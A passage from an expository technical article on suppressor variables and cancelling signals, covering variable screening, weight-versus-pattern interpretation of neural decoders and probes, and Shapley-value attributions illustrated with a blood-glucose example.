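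Ranking columns by their covariance with the target can also succeed where the lasso fails, when the relevant columns are nearly redundant. In an example adapted from Genovese and colleagues, three relevant columns each have a coefficient of 1. The first correlates at −0.5 with the second and at 0.85 with the third, while the second and third are uncorrelated. An irrelevant column correlates at 0.1 with the first column only. The relevant columns have covariances of 1.35, 0.5 and 1.85 with the target, so ranking places all three above the irrelevant column, whose covariance is 0.1. The lasso fails because the coefficients from regressing the irrelevant column on the relevant ones sum to about 2.4, above the limit of 1.

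### Signals with equal and opposite signs

When columns follow an order, as in a time series, neighboring columns are often correlated. If two neighbors have correlation $r$ and both have coefficient $b$, each has covariance $b(1 + r)$ with the target. If their coefficients are $b$ and $-b$, the covariances shrink to $b(1 - r)$ in magnitude.

*Covariate Assisted Screening and Estimation* (Ke, Jin and Fan, 2014) presents a method called CASE for data of this kind. CASE takes differences between neighboring columns' correlations, which removes most of the correlation between distant columns. It then links the columns that remain strongly related, tests small groups of linked columns together, and re-examines the groups that pass to remove false positives.

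One of their simulations is a time series with 5,000 columns, in which adjacent columns correlate at 0.54. If two neighboring signals of size 5 have the same sign, each column's covariance with the response is 7.7, but if the signs are opposite, it is only 2.3 in magnitude. The noise in these covariances has a standard deviation of 1, so chance alone would produce a value of around 4 somewhere among 5,000 columns, and ranking columns by covariance would easily miss the pair with opposite signs.

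SCAD and MC+ are related to the lasso but penalize large coefficients less. An error means that a method wrongly classified a column's coefficient as positive, negative or zero. With about 254 signals of random sign, the average numbers of errors were as follows.

| Method | Signal size 4 | Signal size 6 | Signal size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 118.0 | 26.3 | 4.3 |
| Lasso | 145.2 | 60.2 | 26.0 |
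| SCAD | 140.6 | 42.8 | 8.0 |
| MC+ | 108.6 | 20.4 | 2.6 |

CASE clearly beat the lasso in this experiment, but MC+ beat CASE in all 15 settings. When Ke and colleagues controlled the signs of neighboring signals, the lasso made fewer errors than CASE if the signs were equal, but CASE usually made fewer if they were opposite.

Signs mattered much less in the other application, finding sudden jumps in a noisy series. With about 71 jumps, half up and half down, CASE made 14.3 errors, and SaRa, which compares averages just before and after each point, made 25.0. With all the jumps upward, CASE made 13.4 errors and SaRa made 24.3. Both methods use local differences, which already remove most of the correlation between columns.

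The lasso did very badly at this task. In a series with about 388 jumps (the paper's table misprints this as 338), it made 370 errors even at the largest signal size, compared with 4.8 for CASE and 388 for selecting nothing.

### The cost of trying every pair

A search through every pair of columns would not depend on any column standing out by itself. For 10,000 columns, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000$$

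Checking every pair among 10,000 columns is manageable because the formula for two features needs only three correlations per pair. At a million pairs per second, it would take 50 seconds. At the same speed, checking all 167 billion triples would take about two days, and checking all groups of four would take 13 years.

The statistical cost is harder to avoid. If the target is normally distributed and unrelated to two columns, the probability that their joint $R^2$ in a sample of $n$ rows exceeds a value $R^2$ by chance is

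$$P = (1 - R^2)^{(n-3)/2}$$

With 100 rows, about one in 50 million useless pairs is expected to exceed an $R^2$ of 0.31. A simple correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent by dividing 5 percent by the number of tests. A pair then needs a joint $R^2$ of at least 0.35 to pass, compared with 0.19 for one column in a single-column search. Ke and colleagues make the same objection to exhaustive search, arguing that testing more groups than necessary raises the threshold and misses weaker signals. CASE avoids much of this problem because the number of linked groups grows roughly in proportion to the number of columns, as long as each column has few links.

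Searching pairs can still be well worth it for strongly cancelled signals, despite the higher threshold. The two strain gauges, with a joint $R^2$ of 1, would pass it easily, even if independent noise reduced their joint $R^2$ to 0.5. In a search through single columns, neither gauge would come close to 0.19. Searching pairs is a sensible addition to ranking when someone suspects shared noise, though it won't find a signal that appears only when three or more columns are combined.

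### Networks trained to select columns

Selection methods that learn from simulated tables are a recent alternative. In *Amortized Nonlinear Variable Selection with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) trained a network called MambaPFN on up to 320,000 synthetic data sets. Like TabPFN, it needs no further training for a new table, but it outputs the probability that each column is relevant, whereas TabPFN predicts the target.

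Zhu and Zhu count a column as relevant if it belongs to the target's Markov blanket, the smallest set of columns that makes all the others uninformative about the target. In a causal diagram, this set normally consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The empty weight at the depot is in the last group, because it and the cargo both affect the scale reading. The network therefore trains on examples that label suppressors as relevant even when they have no marginal association with the target.

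The method does make assumptions about cancellation, but mostly about a different kind. In one of the paper's examples, $x_1$ affects the target, and both affect $x_2$:

$$y = x_1 + \varepsilon \qquad\quad x_2 = y + x_1 + \varepsilon'$$

If $x_1$ and both noise terms are independent with a variance of 1, $x_1$ correlates with the target at 0.71. But once $x_2$ is known, $x_1$ adds nothing to the prediction, because its direct relation to the target and the indirect one through $x_2$ cancel exactly. Labelling columns from the diagram would therefore mark $x_1$ as relevant when it is not needed. To keep the labels correct, Zhu and Zhu exclude such structures from the training data, along with functions in which some values of one input remove the effect of another. They also assume that no column is an exact function of the others, which rules out the depot example unless the weights contain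 noise.

These restrictions still allow Fan and Lv's example, where $x_4$ is uncorrelated with the target but has a large coefficient. However, randomly generated tables may contain few cancellations that strong, so the network may have been trained on few examples of them.

In simulations with 15 to 35 columns, MambaPFN typically identified the relevant columns more accurately than the lasso and seven other methods. The paper does not test it on thousands of columns, which would take much more computation because the network compares every column with every other for each row of data. A table with 10,000 columns would require 100 million comparisons per row in each layer.

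Zhu and Zhu also applied MambaPFN to a table of 40,949 Facebook posts with 53 columns, to predict how many new comments each post would receive. It selected only three columns, and a separate network trained on those three predicted better than networks trained on the other methods' selections. One of the three was the change in the number of comments between 24-hour periods, a difference the table's creators had already calculated.

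## Linear decoders of brain recordings and network activations

Finding a suppressor among thousands of columns improves predictions, but it can mislead someone who wants to know where a signal comes from. Neuroscientists record brain activity through many channels at once, such as electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or the small cubes of tissue in a functional MRI scan. They often train a decoder, a model that uses all the channels to predict, for example, which hand a person is imagining moving. Most decoders are linear, and their coefficients, which neuroscientists call weights, are easily misread as a map of where the signal comes from in the brain.

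Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on a map of a linear model's weights could cut the wrong tissue and miss the intended target. An engineer building a brain-computer interface for a paralyzed patient doesn't have this problem, because the interface only needs accurate predictions.

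### From weights to patterns

Their simplest example is a subtraction like the one at the depot. The two channels are $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where the disturbance $d$ could be the heartbeat. The weights are 1 and −1, so the channels look equally important on a map of the weights.

A decoder computes an estimate of the signal, $\hat s$, from the channels. To find out where the signal appears, we need a model that runs the other way and describes each channel in terms of the estimate:

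$$x_i = a_i\hat s + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the channel's pattern, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the channel that does not correlate with the decoder's output. If every variable has a mean of zero, multiplying both sides by $\hat s$ and averaging gives $\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \hat s) = a_i\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$. Because $\hat s$ is a weighted sum of the channels, the covariances on the left are the entries of $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the channels and $w$ the list of weights. The patterns are therefore

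$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

In other words, a channel's pattern is the slope from a simple regression of that channel on the decoder's output. If the signal has variance 1 and the disturbance has variance 25, the calculation for the two channels is

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 26 & 25 \\ 25 & 25 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

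The output is $s$ itself, with variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). It correctly places the signal in channel 1 only.

Weights and patterns would be proportional if the channels were uncorrelated and had equal variances, but brain recordings almost never meet this condition. The weight of a noise channel can also have any size and either sign. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the general form. If $x_1 = a_1s + d_1\rho$ and $x_2 = d_2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the disturbance, the weights are

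$$w_1 = \frac{1}{a_1} \qquad\quad w_2 = -\frac{d_1}{a_1d_2}$$

An electrode that picks up the disturbance at a tenth of the strength therefore needs a weight ten times as large. If it picks up the disturbance with the opposite sign, its weight is positive.

Haufe and colleagues also construct a classification example in which the noise differs between the two channels. The average of channel 1 is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. When noise raises channel 2 by one unit, it lowers channel 1 by two units on average. The best classifier therefore computes $x_1 + 2x_2$, which gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Its accuracy is 99 percent, compared with 93 percent for channel 1 alone.

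A noise channel gets a large weight only when it is a good record of the noise in another channel. If channel 2 also has independent noise of variance $v$, its weight relative to that of channel 1 is $-25/(25 + v)$. This ratio is $-0.5$ when $v = 25$ and $-0.1$ when $v = 225$.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a channel with zero weight carries no signal. If channel 2 is a noisier copy of channel 1, its weight is zero because it adds nothing to the prediction, but its pattern is as large as channel 1's.

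The channels can also be moments in time. A decoder that detects the response to a flash of light may subtract the activity just before the flash as a baseline, which gives that moment a large weight. Haufe and colleagues point out that someone reading the weights could wrongly conclude that the activity before the flash contained information about it.

### A simulated grid and a real recording

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from an 8 × 8 grid of channels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 measurements each and trained logistic regressions, a type of linear classifier, to tell two experimental conditions apart. The table shows how closely each kind of map matched the true location of the signal.

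| Map | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty on absolute values (as in the lasso) | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on squares (as in ridge regression) | 0.76 |
| Each channel's correlation with the condition | 0.87 |
| Each channel's covariance with the condition | 0.96–0.99 |
| Patterns from any of the three classifiers | 0.96–0.99 |

All three classifiers put large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were stable enough across data sets to have passed a significance test. The penalties helped somewhat, but a decoder with few nonzero weights can still include noise channels, because subtracting the noise requires them. Correlations did worse than covariances because the disturbance raised the variance in the upper left corner, which lowers a correlation but not a covariance.

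They also analyzed a real five-minute EEG recording, made with 59 electrodes on one person sitting in a parked car with eyes closed. They used a separation method to extract five components of the alpha rhythm, a strong oscillation at 8 to 13 cycles per second that occurs at rest. The true sources are unknown, so they checked the components against a physical model. A small active region of the brain acts roughly like a dipole, a pair of opposite electrical poles, and produces a smooth field across the scalp. For each component, they searched for the single dipole whose field best matched the map of the pattern, and did the same for the map of the weights. The match was between 0.96 and 0.98 for the patterns and between 0.27 and 0.56 for the weights.

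The patterns placed two of the sources near the motor areas and three in the visual areas at the back of the head, which agrees with earlier research on these rhythms. The weights were largest over the center of the head, even for the components from the back. These results are good evidence that the patterns behave like physical fields, but they come from one person and do not prove that every source is in the right place.

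### A pattern is only as clean as the decoder

The pattern describes how each channel varies with the decoder's output, so any noise left in the output also affects the pattern. Suppose the decoder for $s + d$ and $d$ has weights of 1 and −0.9 instead of 1 and −1, as a penalty on large weights might produce. Its output is then $s + 0.1d$, which still predicts the signal with an $R^2$ of 0.8. But the pattern is (2.8, 2.0), so the channel that contains no signal looks almost as important as the one that does. A small error in the weights has this effect because the disturbance is so much larger than the signal.

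Haufe and colleagues advise checking a decoder's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern. In this example an $R^2$ of 0.8 would probably reassure most people, so the check can miss the problem when the disturbance is strong. Calculating each channel's covariance with the target instead of the decoder's output avoids the problem, and gives (1, 0) however poor the decoder is. But those covariances describe the data rather than the decoder. For this reason, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, which applies the conversion to single predictions of nonlinear models, uses the model's output.

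For an ordinary least-squares decoder, the two calculations give the same map. Its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}c$, with $c$ again the covariances with the target, so

$$\Sigma w = \Sigma\Sigma^{-1}c = c$$

The pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the target. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that in this case training a decoder improves the prediction but adds nothing to the map. The conversion is more useful when the decoder has a penalty, or when there is no known target, as with the alpha rhythm.

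This also explains why a pattern can hide how well features predict together. For the two strain gauges, the weights are 1 and −1 and the patterns are 0.5 and −0.5. These patterns are correct, since each reading contains half the bending, but 0.5 is tiny next to each reading's standard deviation of about 5. The patterns don't show that the two gauges together recover the bending exactly. If the drift had the same variance but were independent in each gauge, the best decoder's patterns would still be equal in size and opposite in sign, so a map scaled to its largest value would look identical, even though the joint $R^2$ would be 0.02 instead of 1.

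Weights therefore overstate how much of the signal a single channel carries, and patterns don't show how well the channels predict in combination. The surgeon needs patterns, but an engineer who used them to decide which electrodes to remove could discard the one the decoder depends on.

Many neuroscientists compromise by using a searchlight, which trains a separate decoder on each small region of the brain and maps its accuracy. A searchlight that covered both strain gauges would reach an $R^2$ of 1. But it can't show which channel in the region carries the signal, and it can't use a noise channel outside the region to improve its prediction.

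### Untuned neurons

Individual neurons can act as suppressors too. A neuron is tuned to a stimulus if its average firing rate depends on the stimulus, and untuned if it doesn't. Firing rates also vary across repeats of the same stimulus, and neurons often share some of this variation, which neuroscientists call noise correlations. According to *The Sign Rule and Beyond*, noise correlations can improve decoding, worsen it or have little effect, depending on how the neurons respond to the stimulus and how their noise is correlated.

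For an untuned neuron paired with a tuned one, the formula for two features becomes very simple. Setting $r_2$ to zero gives

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

A positive or negative correlation between the two neurons helps. The gain from one untuned neuron is usually small, because a correlation of 0.1 raises $R^2$ by only 1 percent. Fifty untuned neurons that each correlate at 0.1 with the tuned neuron, but not with each other, would double $R^2$. If they also correlated at 0.1 with each other, $R^2$ would rise by only 9 percent, because their information about the noise would mostly overlap.

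In *Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles*, Leavitt, Pieper and colleagues (2017) found the effect in recordings from the prefrontal cortex during a memory task. The small groups of neurons that allowed the best decoding often included neurons poorly tuned to what the animal had to remember.

*Control of working memory by phase–amplitude coupling of human hippocampal neurons* studied 36 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients memorized pictures from five categories. The study compared "category neurons", whose firing rate depended on the picture's category, with "PAC neurons", whose firing was related to the interplay between slow and fast brain rhythms. While patients looked at a picture, a decoder using category neurons in the hippocampus identified its category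 73 percent of the time. With PAC neurons that were not also category neurons, the decoder was correct 26 percent of the time, not significantly better than the 20 percent expected by chance (p = 0.16).

The researchers then decoded the category while patients held the picture in memory. Adding single PAC neurons to the best group of neurons significantly improved decoding (p < 0.001). To test whether noise correlations were responsible, they shuffled each neuron's trials within each condition. Shuffling keeps each neuron's responses to the pictures but breaks the fluctuations it shares with other neurons. After shuffling, adding PAC neurons no longer helped (p = 0.91).

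The shuffling test is stronger evidence than the 26 percent figure. A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out weak tuning, but shuffling would have preserved any benefit from that tuning. Some PAC neurons were also category neurons, which could have confounded the result, but removing only the PAC neurons that were not category neurons reduced accuracy by a similar amount. In the amygdala, by contrast, PAC neurons improved decoding even after shuffling, so they seem to have carried information of their own.

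The study also measured the angle between the direction in which activity changes with the picture category and the direction in which it fluctuates within a category. The angle was about 69 degrees and became smaller after shuffling. For the two strain gauges it is 90 degrees, because bending moves the readings in opposite directions and drift moves them in the same direction. There is some evidence that the brain itself benefits, since the correlations between PAC and category neurons were stronger on trials where patients answered correctly and quickly (p = 0.028), though this doesn't establish that the correlations caused the faster answers.

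This benefit does not appear in all recordings. *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions* reports that noise correlations made decoding slightly worse in recordings from two brain areas that process motion, with a median difference of 2.7 percent in the decoder's threshold. Positive noise correlations typically harm decoding when neurons have similar tuning, just as shared drift would harm the measurement if both strain gauges responded to bending in the same direction.

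The effect of noise correlations also depends on the decoder. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* studied the part of a rat's brain that receives signals from the whiskers. Removing noise correlations improved performance by 44 percent on average when the decoder simply pooled the neurons' responses, but had no systematic effect when the decoder used the best possible weights. Pooling adds up the shared noise, while a decoder with suitable weights can subtract much of it.

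### Probes and steering in neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks use the same kind of decoder, which they call a linear probe. A probe uses a network's activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce, to predict whether the input has some property, for example whether a sentence is true or a picture contains stripes. Some researchers also use probes for a form of steering, in which they add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations to try to make the network behave as if the property were present. A common alternative is to add the difference of means, which is the average activation for inputs with the property minus the average for inputs without it.

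The weight-to-pattern conversion connects the two methods. Linear discriminant analysis is a standard classifier for two classes that vary in the same way around different averages. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the two classes, its weights and their pattern are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) \qquad\quad a \propto \Sigma w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The difference of means is therefore the probe's pattern, up to a constant factor. For other probes, such as logistic regression, this may be only approximately true.

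The classifier that computes $x_1 + 2x_2$ shows why the choice matters. If the two channels are two neurons in a network and we want to turn an average input without the property into one with it, the probe's output must rise from −1.5 to 1.5.

| | Starting point | After adding the difference of means | After adding a multiple of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
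| Probe output | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The probe gives the same result for both changes. But moving along the difference of means takes the activations to the average for inputs with the property, while moving along the weights takes them to a combination that rarely occurs. If the activations are normally distributed, fewer than 1 percent of real inputs with the property are this far from the average, accounting for the correlation between the neurons. Moving along the weights takes neuron 1, the only one that varies with the property, only a fifth of the way to its average for those inputs. It also shifts neuron 2 by about three standard deviations, which could disturb anything else the network uses that neuron for.

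Whether steering with the weights fails depends on how the later layers use these neurons. If those layers respond only to neuron 1, steering with the weights produces a fifth of the intended effect. If they compute $x_1 + 2x_2$, both changes have the same effect on that quantity, but steering with the weights changes the activations less. The probe's accuracy doesn't show which case holds, because it measures how well the label can be extracted from the activations rather than how the network uses them.

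The difference of means also includes any other differences between the two groups of inputs. If the true sentences in the examples are longer than the false ones, adding the difference may also make the network behave as if the sentence were longer. Haufe and colleagues describe a similar problem in EEG, where a large artifact that correlates only slightly with the target can dominate a map of covariances.

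Chance differences can do the same. Suppose a neuron unrelated to the property has a standard deviation of 100. With 200 examples in each group, its averages in the two groups will typically differ by about 10, more than three times the real difference of 3 in neuron 1. Most of the steering vector would then be noise. A probe would give the noisy neuron a much smaller weight because it accounts for the neuron's variance.

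Penalizing a probe's weights moves them toward the difference of means. With a ridge penalty of size $\lambda$, the weights become $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the two-neuron example, the angle between the weights and the difference of means is 63 degrees without a penalty, 15 degrees with $\lambda = 1$, and 2 degrees with $\lambda = 10$. A comparison of probe weights and the difference of means for steering can therefore depend heavily on how strongly the researchers penalized the probe.

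Partial least squares is a regression method popular in chemistry. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) explain in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* that its first component points in the direction of greatest covariance with the target, which for two classes is the difference of means. Adding more components brings the model closer to the least-squares weights.

For the strain gauges, one component is enough, because the covariances and the weights are both proportional to (1, −1). For $s + d$ and $d$, the first component uses only channel 1 and has an $R^2$ of 0.04, and adding the second raises $R^2$ to 1. Real data can fall between these extremes. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, to predict how pleasant people find the words. Components after the second raised $R^2$ only from about 0.60 to 0.63, although the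 third and fourth were both highly significant.

They also caution that a probe can pass a valid significance test while relying on features that are not part of the concept. For example, including neuron 2 raises the probe's accuracy from 93 to 99 percent, and the improvement would hold on new inputs, but the neuron's average activation is the same with and without the property.

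## A blood sugar test after breakfast

A map of decoder weights can credit a channel that contains no signal, and an explanation of one patient's test result can make the same mistake. Martin and Haufe use the example of patients who are tested for diabetes after ignoring the instruction not to eat breakfast. Blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates in the breakfast, $C$, measured in grams, and on diabetes, $Y$, which is 1 for patients who have the disease and 0 for the rest:

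$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

The numbers are simplified. Breakfasts average 60 g with a standard deviation of 25 g, the noise $U$ has a standard deviation of 10, and 15 percent of patients have diabetes. Breakfast size is unrelated to diabetes.

The variance of the glucose reading is 404, of which diabetes contributes 204, breakfast 100 and noise 100. A linear model that predicts diabetes from glucose alone therefore has an $R^2$ of 204/404, or 0.50. Carbohydrates alone have an $R^2$ of 0. With both features, the model can subtract $0.4C$ from the reading, which removes the variance due to breakfast and raises $R^2$ to 204/304, or 0.67. The best linear model is

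$$\hat y = 0.15 + 0.0168\,(G - 115) - 0.0067\,(C - 60)$$

where 115 and 60 are the averages. Carbohydrates are a classical suppressor, like the verbal test for pilots. If we divide the $R^2$ by the Shapley rule, they get half of the gain of 17 percentage points, which is about 8 points, and glucose gets the other 59.

### Two healthy patients

Suppose Anna and Ben are both healthy and their readings contain no noise. Anna ate 60 g of carbohydrates and Ben ate 110 g. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the marginal Shapley value of a feature in a linear model as its coefficient times the feature's deviation from its average, so the values are easy to calculate.

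| | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Prediction | Shapley value of glucose | Shapley value of carbohydrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 g | 109 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Ben | 110 g | 129 | 0.05 | +0.23 | −0.34 |

The model makes the same prediction for Anna and Ben, because both have a glucose level of 85 after subtracting the effect of breakfast. That is 6 below the average for all patients, 91, which lowers both predictions by 0.10. But their explanations look very different. Ben's seems to show a worrying glucose level, outweighed by a breakfast that makes diabetes less likely.

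Ben's extra 50 g of carbohydrates raised his glucose by 20. This adds 0.34 to the Shapley value of glucose and subtracts 0.34 from that of carbohydrates. A breakfast of 160 g would add and subtract another 0.34 without changing the prediction. An additive explanation has one number for each column and none for the difference between columns, so it can only represent a successful subtraction as two large effects that happen to offset each other.

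The Shapley values correctly describe the formula, but they depend only on the coefficients, the averages and the patient's own measurements, so they don't reflect how the two features are related. Suppose $C$ were instead the dose of a drug that prevents diabetes and has no effect on glucose. A model with the same coefficients and averages would give Ben the same values, and this time reading −0.34 as a sign of protection would be correct.

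Conditional Shapley values do account for the relation between the features. If linear regression fills in the missing feature, Anna's values are −0.09 for glucose and −0.01 for carbohydrates, and Ben's are +0.04 and −0.14. The numbers are smaller, but Ben's large breakfast still appears to be evidence against diabetes.

### Glucose as a common effect

In a causal diagram of the example, one arrow runs from carbohydrates to glucose and another from diabetes to glucose. A variable with two incoming arrows is called a *collider*. Two causes of a collider can be unrelated in the population and yet become related among cases with the same value of the collider. The exact probabilities for patients with a glucose reading of 129 show how strong this effect can be:

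| Carbohydrates eaten | Probability of diabetes, all patients | Probability of diabetes if glucose is 129 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 15% | 99.8% |
| 60 g | 15% | 15% |
| 110 g | 15% | 0.006% |

A large breakfast is enough to explain a glucose reading of 129, but after a small one, the reading is hard to explain without diabetes. So once the glucose level is known, eating more carbohydrates is evidence against diabetes, even though it doesn't prevent the disease. This effect is known as collider bias, and Martin and Haufe treat it and suppression as two aspects of the same phenomenon. They call any feature a suppressor if a path with a collider connects it to the target, even if the feature is also associated with the target on its own.

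Here too, eating fewer carbohydrates affects the prediction differently from reporting fewer. If Ben had eaten only 60 g, his glucose would have been 109 and the prediction would still have been 0.05. But if he ate 110 g and told the nurse 60 g, the model would receive a glucose reading of 129 with an ordinary breakfast, and its prediction would rise to 0.38. That increase of 0.34 is the marginal Shapley value of carbohydrates with its sign reversed, so the Shapley value correctly describes the effect of entering a different number but not of eating a different breakfast.

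In *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables*, Kim (2019) studied how classical suppressors arise, using algorithms that infer causal diagrams from statistical independence. Kim found that they are equivalent to *instrumental variables*, which economists use to measure causal effects. An instrumental variable is related to a supposed cause and is connected to the outcome only through that cause.

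In this example, carbohydrates could serve as an instrument for testing whether high glucose causes diabetes. The estimated effect is the covariance of carbohydrates with diabetes divided by their covariance with glucose, which is 0/250 = 0. This is correct because diabetes raises glucose, not the other way round. An ordinary regression gives glucose a coefficient of 0.0126 on its own and 0.0168 when carbohydrates are included. Both are wrong as estimates of the causal effect, and adding the suppressor makes the error larger.

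As Kim points out, this explains why two fields give opposite advice. Researchers in educational and psychological measurement want accurate predictions and have long recommended including suppressors, while researchers in causal inference want to estimate causal effects and recommend leaving instrumental variables out of a regression.

### The case for giving carbohydrates no credit

Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation should not give importance to a feature that is unrelated to the target. Their formal requirement is the *statistical association property*. If $e_j$ is the score of feature $x_j$, the property is

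$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is not statistically independent of". A nonzero score must therefore mean that the feature has a marginal association with the target. The requirement works in one direction only, so a feature that has an association can still get a score of zero.

Haufe and colleagues base their argument on what people want from explanations. A doctor who sees a high score for a feature known to be irrelevant may reject a good model. A scientist looking for risk factors may pursue a feature that has nothing to do with the disease, and a patient may try to change it. Haufe and colleagues consider the property necessary for all these purposes but not sufficient. Glucose has the property, but lowering a patient's glucose would not cure diabetes in this example.

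Cancellation also makes it less clear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The breakfast model's output depends only on $G - 0.4C$, which equals $85 + 40Y + U$. Because $C$ cancels, the predictions are independent of breakfast size across patients. It is misleading to say that the model bases its decisions on breakfast, because its carbohydrate coefficient removes the effect of breakfast from those decisions.

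This is persuasive for subtraction but not for interactions. Suppose the target is the product of two independent ±1 features, $y = x_1 \cdot x_2$. Together the features determine the target completely, but neither is related to it alone, so any method with the statistical association property must give both a score of zero. Such a method also can't be additive, because two zeros don't add up to a prediction of +1 or −1. This is a serious problem for scientific discovery, since people hope to use these methods to find unknown genetic interactions, as Haufe and colleagues themselves mention.

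### The case for reporting what the model uses

Other researchers hold that an explanation of a model should describe the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats a person's true properties and the numbers fed into the algorithm as separate variables. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, we should set it to a value and leave the others unaffected, as the marginal version of Shapley values does. On this view, Ben's −0.34 describes the software, and a doctor would be mistaken to read it as a fact about breakfast.

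*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion from axioms. One axiom, Dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the model's output. Conditional Shapley values break this rule. In a real data set on diabetes progression, a linear model used only three of ten features, but the conditional values of the other seven were not zero. Someone using these values to check whether a model ignores a protected attribute such as race could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

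They also found a practical problem with calculating conditional values directly from a table. If no other patient had a glucose reading of exactly 129 or a breakfast of exactly 110 g, either number alone would identify Ben's row. Each feature would then get −0.05, half of the total, whatever the model's coefficients were.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace the values of missing features with those of one chosen reference case, a method they call Baseline Shapley. It satisfies Dummy, but its results depend heavily on the reference. If we compare Ben with a healthy patient who skipped breakfast and has a glucose level of 85, his scores become +0.74 for glucose and −0.74 for carbohydrates. The two scores cancel because the model makes the same prediction for both people.

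Chen and colleagues take the more moderate position that the right choice depends on the application. Their example of when to be "true to the model" is an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is not surprising, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is by definition the change in output from setting that feature to its average. The test also measured only the model's output, so it does not show that the changes would make an applicant more likely to repay.

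To argue for being "true to the data," they took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. When they explained a lasso model, the conditional values ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than the marginal values did. The lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group, and conditional values spread the credit to the others. This result is useful for redundant features but not for suppressors, because the target was a plain sum of genes that were all in the table, so the best model had no shared noise to remove.

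The marginal and conditional values agree on the ±1 product because the features are independent. When both features are +1, each gets ½. That is sensible, but an attribution that is true to the model credits a feature that determines the target together with another in the same way as a feature that only removes noise.

### Five meanings of "irrelevant"

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that researchers who disagree about a feature's importance are often asking different questions. The paper defines several ways a feature can be irrelevant and treats none as correct for all purposes. The table applies these definitions to carbohydrates and to one feature of the ±1 product.

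| Meaning of "irrelevant" | Carbohydrates | One feature of the ±1 product |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal: independent of the target | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Conditional: adds no information once the other features are known | relevant | relevant |
| Risk: leaving it out doesn't make the best prediction worse | relevant | relevant |
| Functional: changing it never changes the model's output | relevant | relevant |
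| Causal: setting it to a new value doesn't change the distribution of the target | irrelevant | irrelevant |

The statistical association property is based on the marginal definition, and Dummy on the functional one. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) is closest to the risk definition, since it counts a feature as important only if leaving it out makes predictions worse. Carbohydrates are important by that standard, because leaving them out lowers $R^2$ by 17 points.

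For the product, changing $x_1$ reverses the target in every case, but it turns as many cases from −1 to +1 as from +1 to −1. The overall distribution therefore stays the same, which explains the product's entry in the last row.

None of the five definitions distinguishes the suppressor from the interacting feature. To tell them apart, we have to set both features at once. If we hold $x_2$ at +1 and switch $x_1$ from −1 to +1, the target changes from −1 to +1. But changing the breakfast from 60 g to 110 g while holding glucose at 129 doesn't change whether anyone has diabetes.

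### Shapley values with causal context

The method that Martin and Haufe propose, *cc-Shapley* (short for causal context Shapley), uses this kind of intervention. When it scores one feature, it treats the others as context and sets them to fixed values instead of merely observing them. In the notation of causal inference, $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means setting the features in $S$, which removes all arrows leading into them. The score is

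$$\phi_{cc}(X_j) = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \gamma(S)\,\bigl(E[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)]\bigr)$$

where $\gamma(S)$ is the usual Shapley weight.

To score carbohydrates with glucose as the context, we set the patient's glucose, for example by using a drip to hold it at 129. The reading then no longer depends on breakfast or on diabetes, so knowing the breakfast gives no information about the disease, and carbohydrates score zero. To score glucose, we set the breakfast and observe the glucose level, which is more informative when we know what the patient ate. The score for glucose therefore includes the help that carbohydrates provide.

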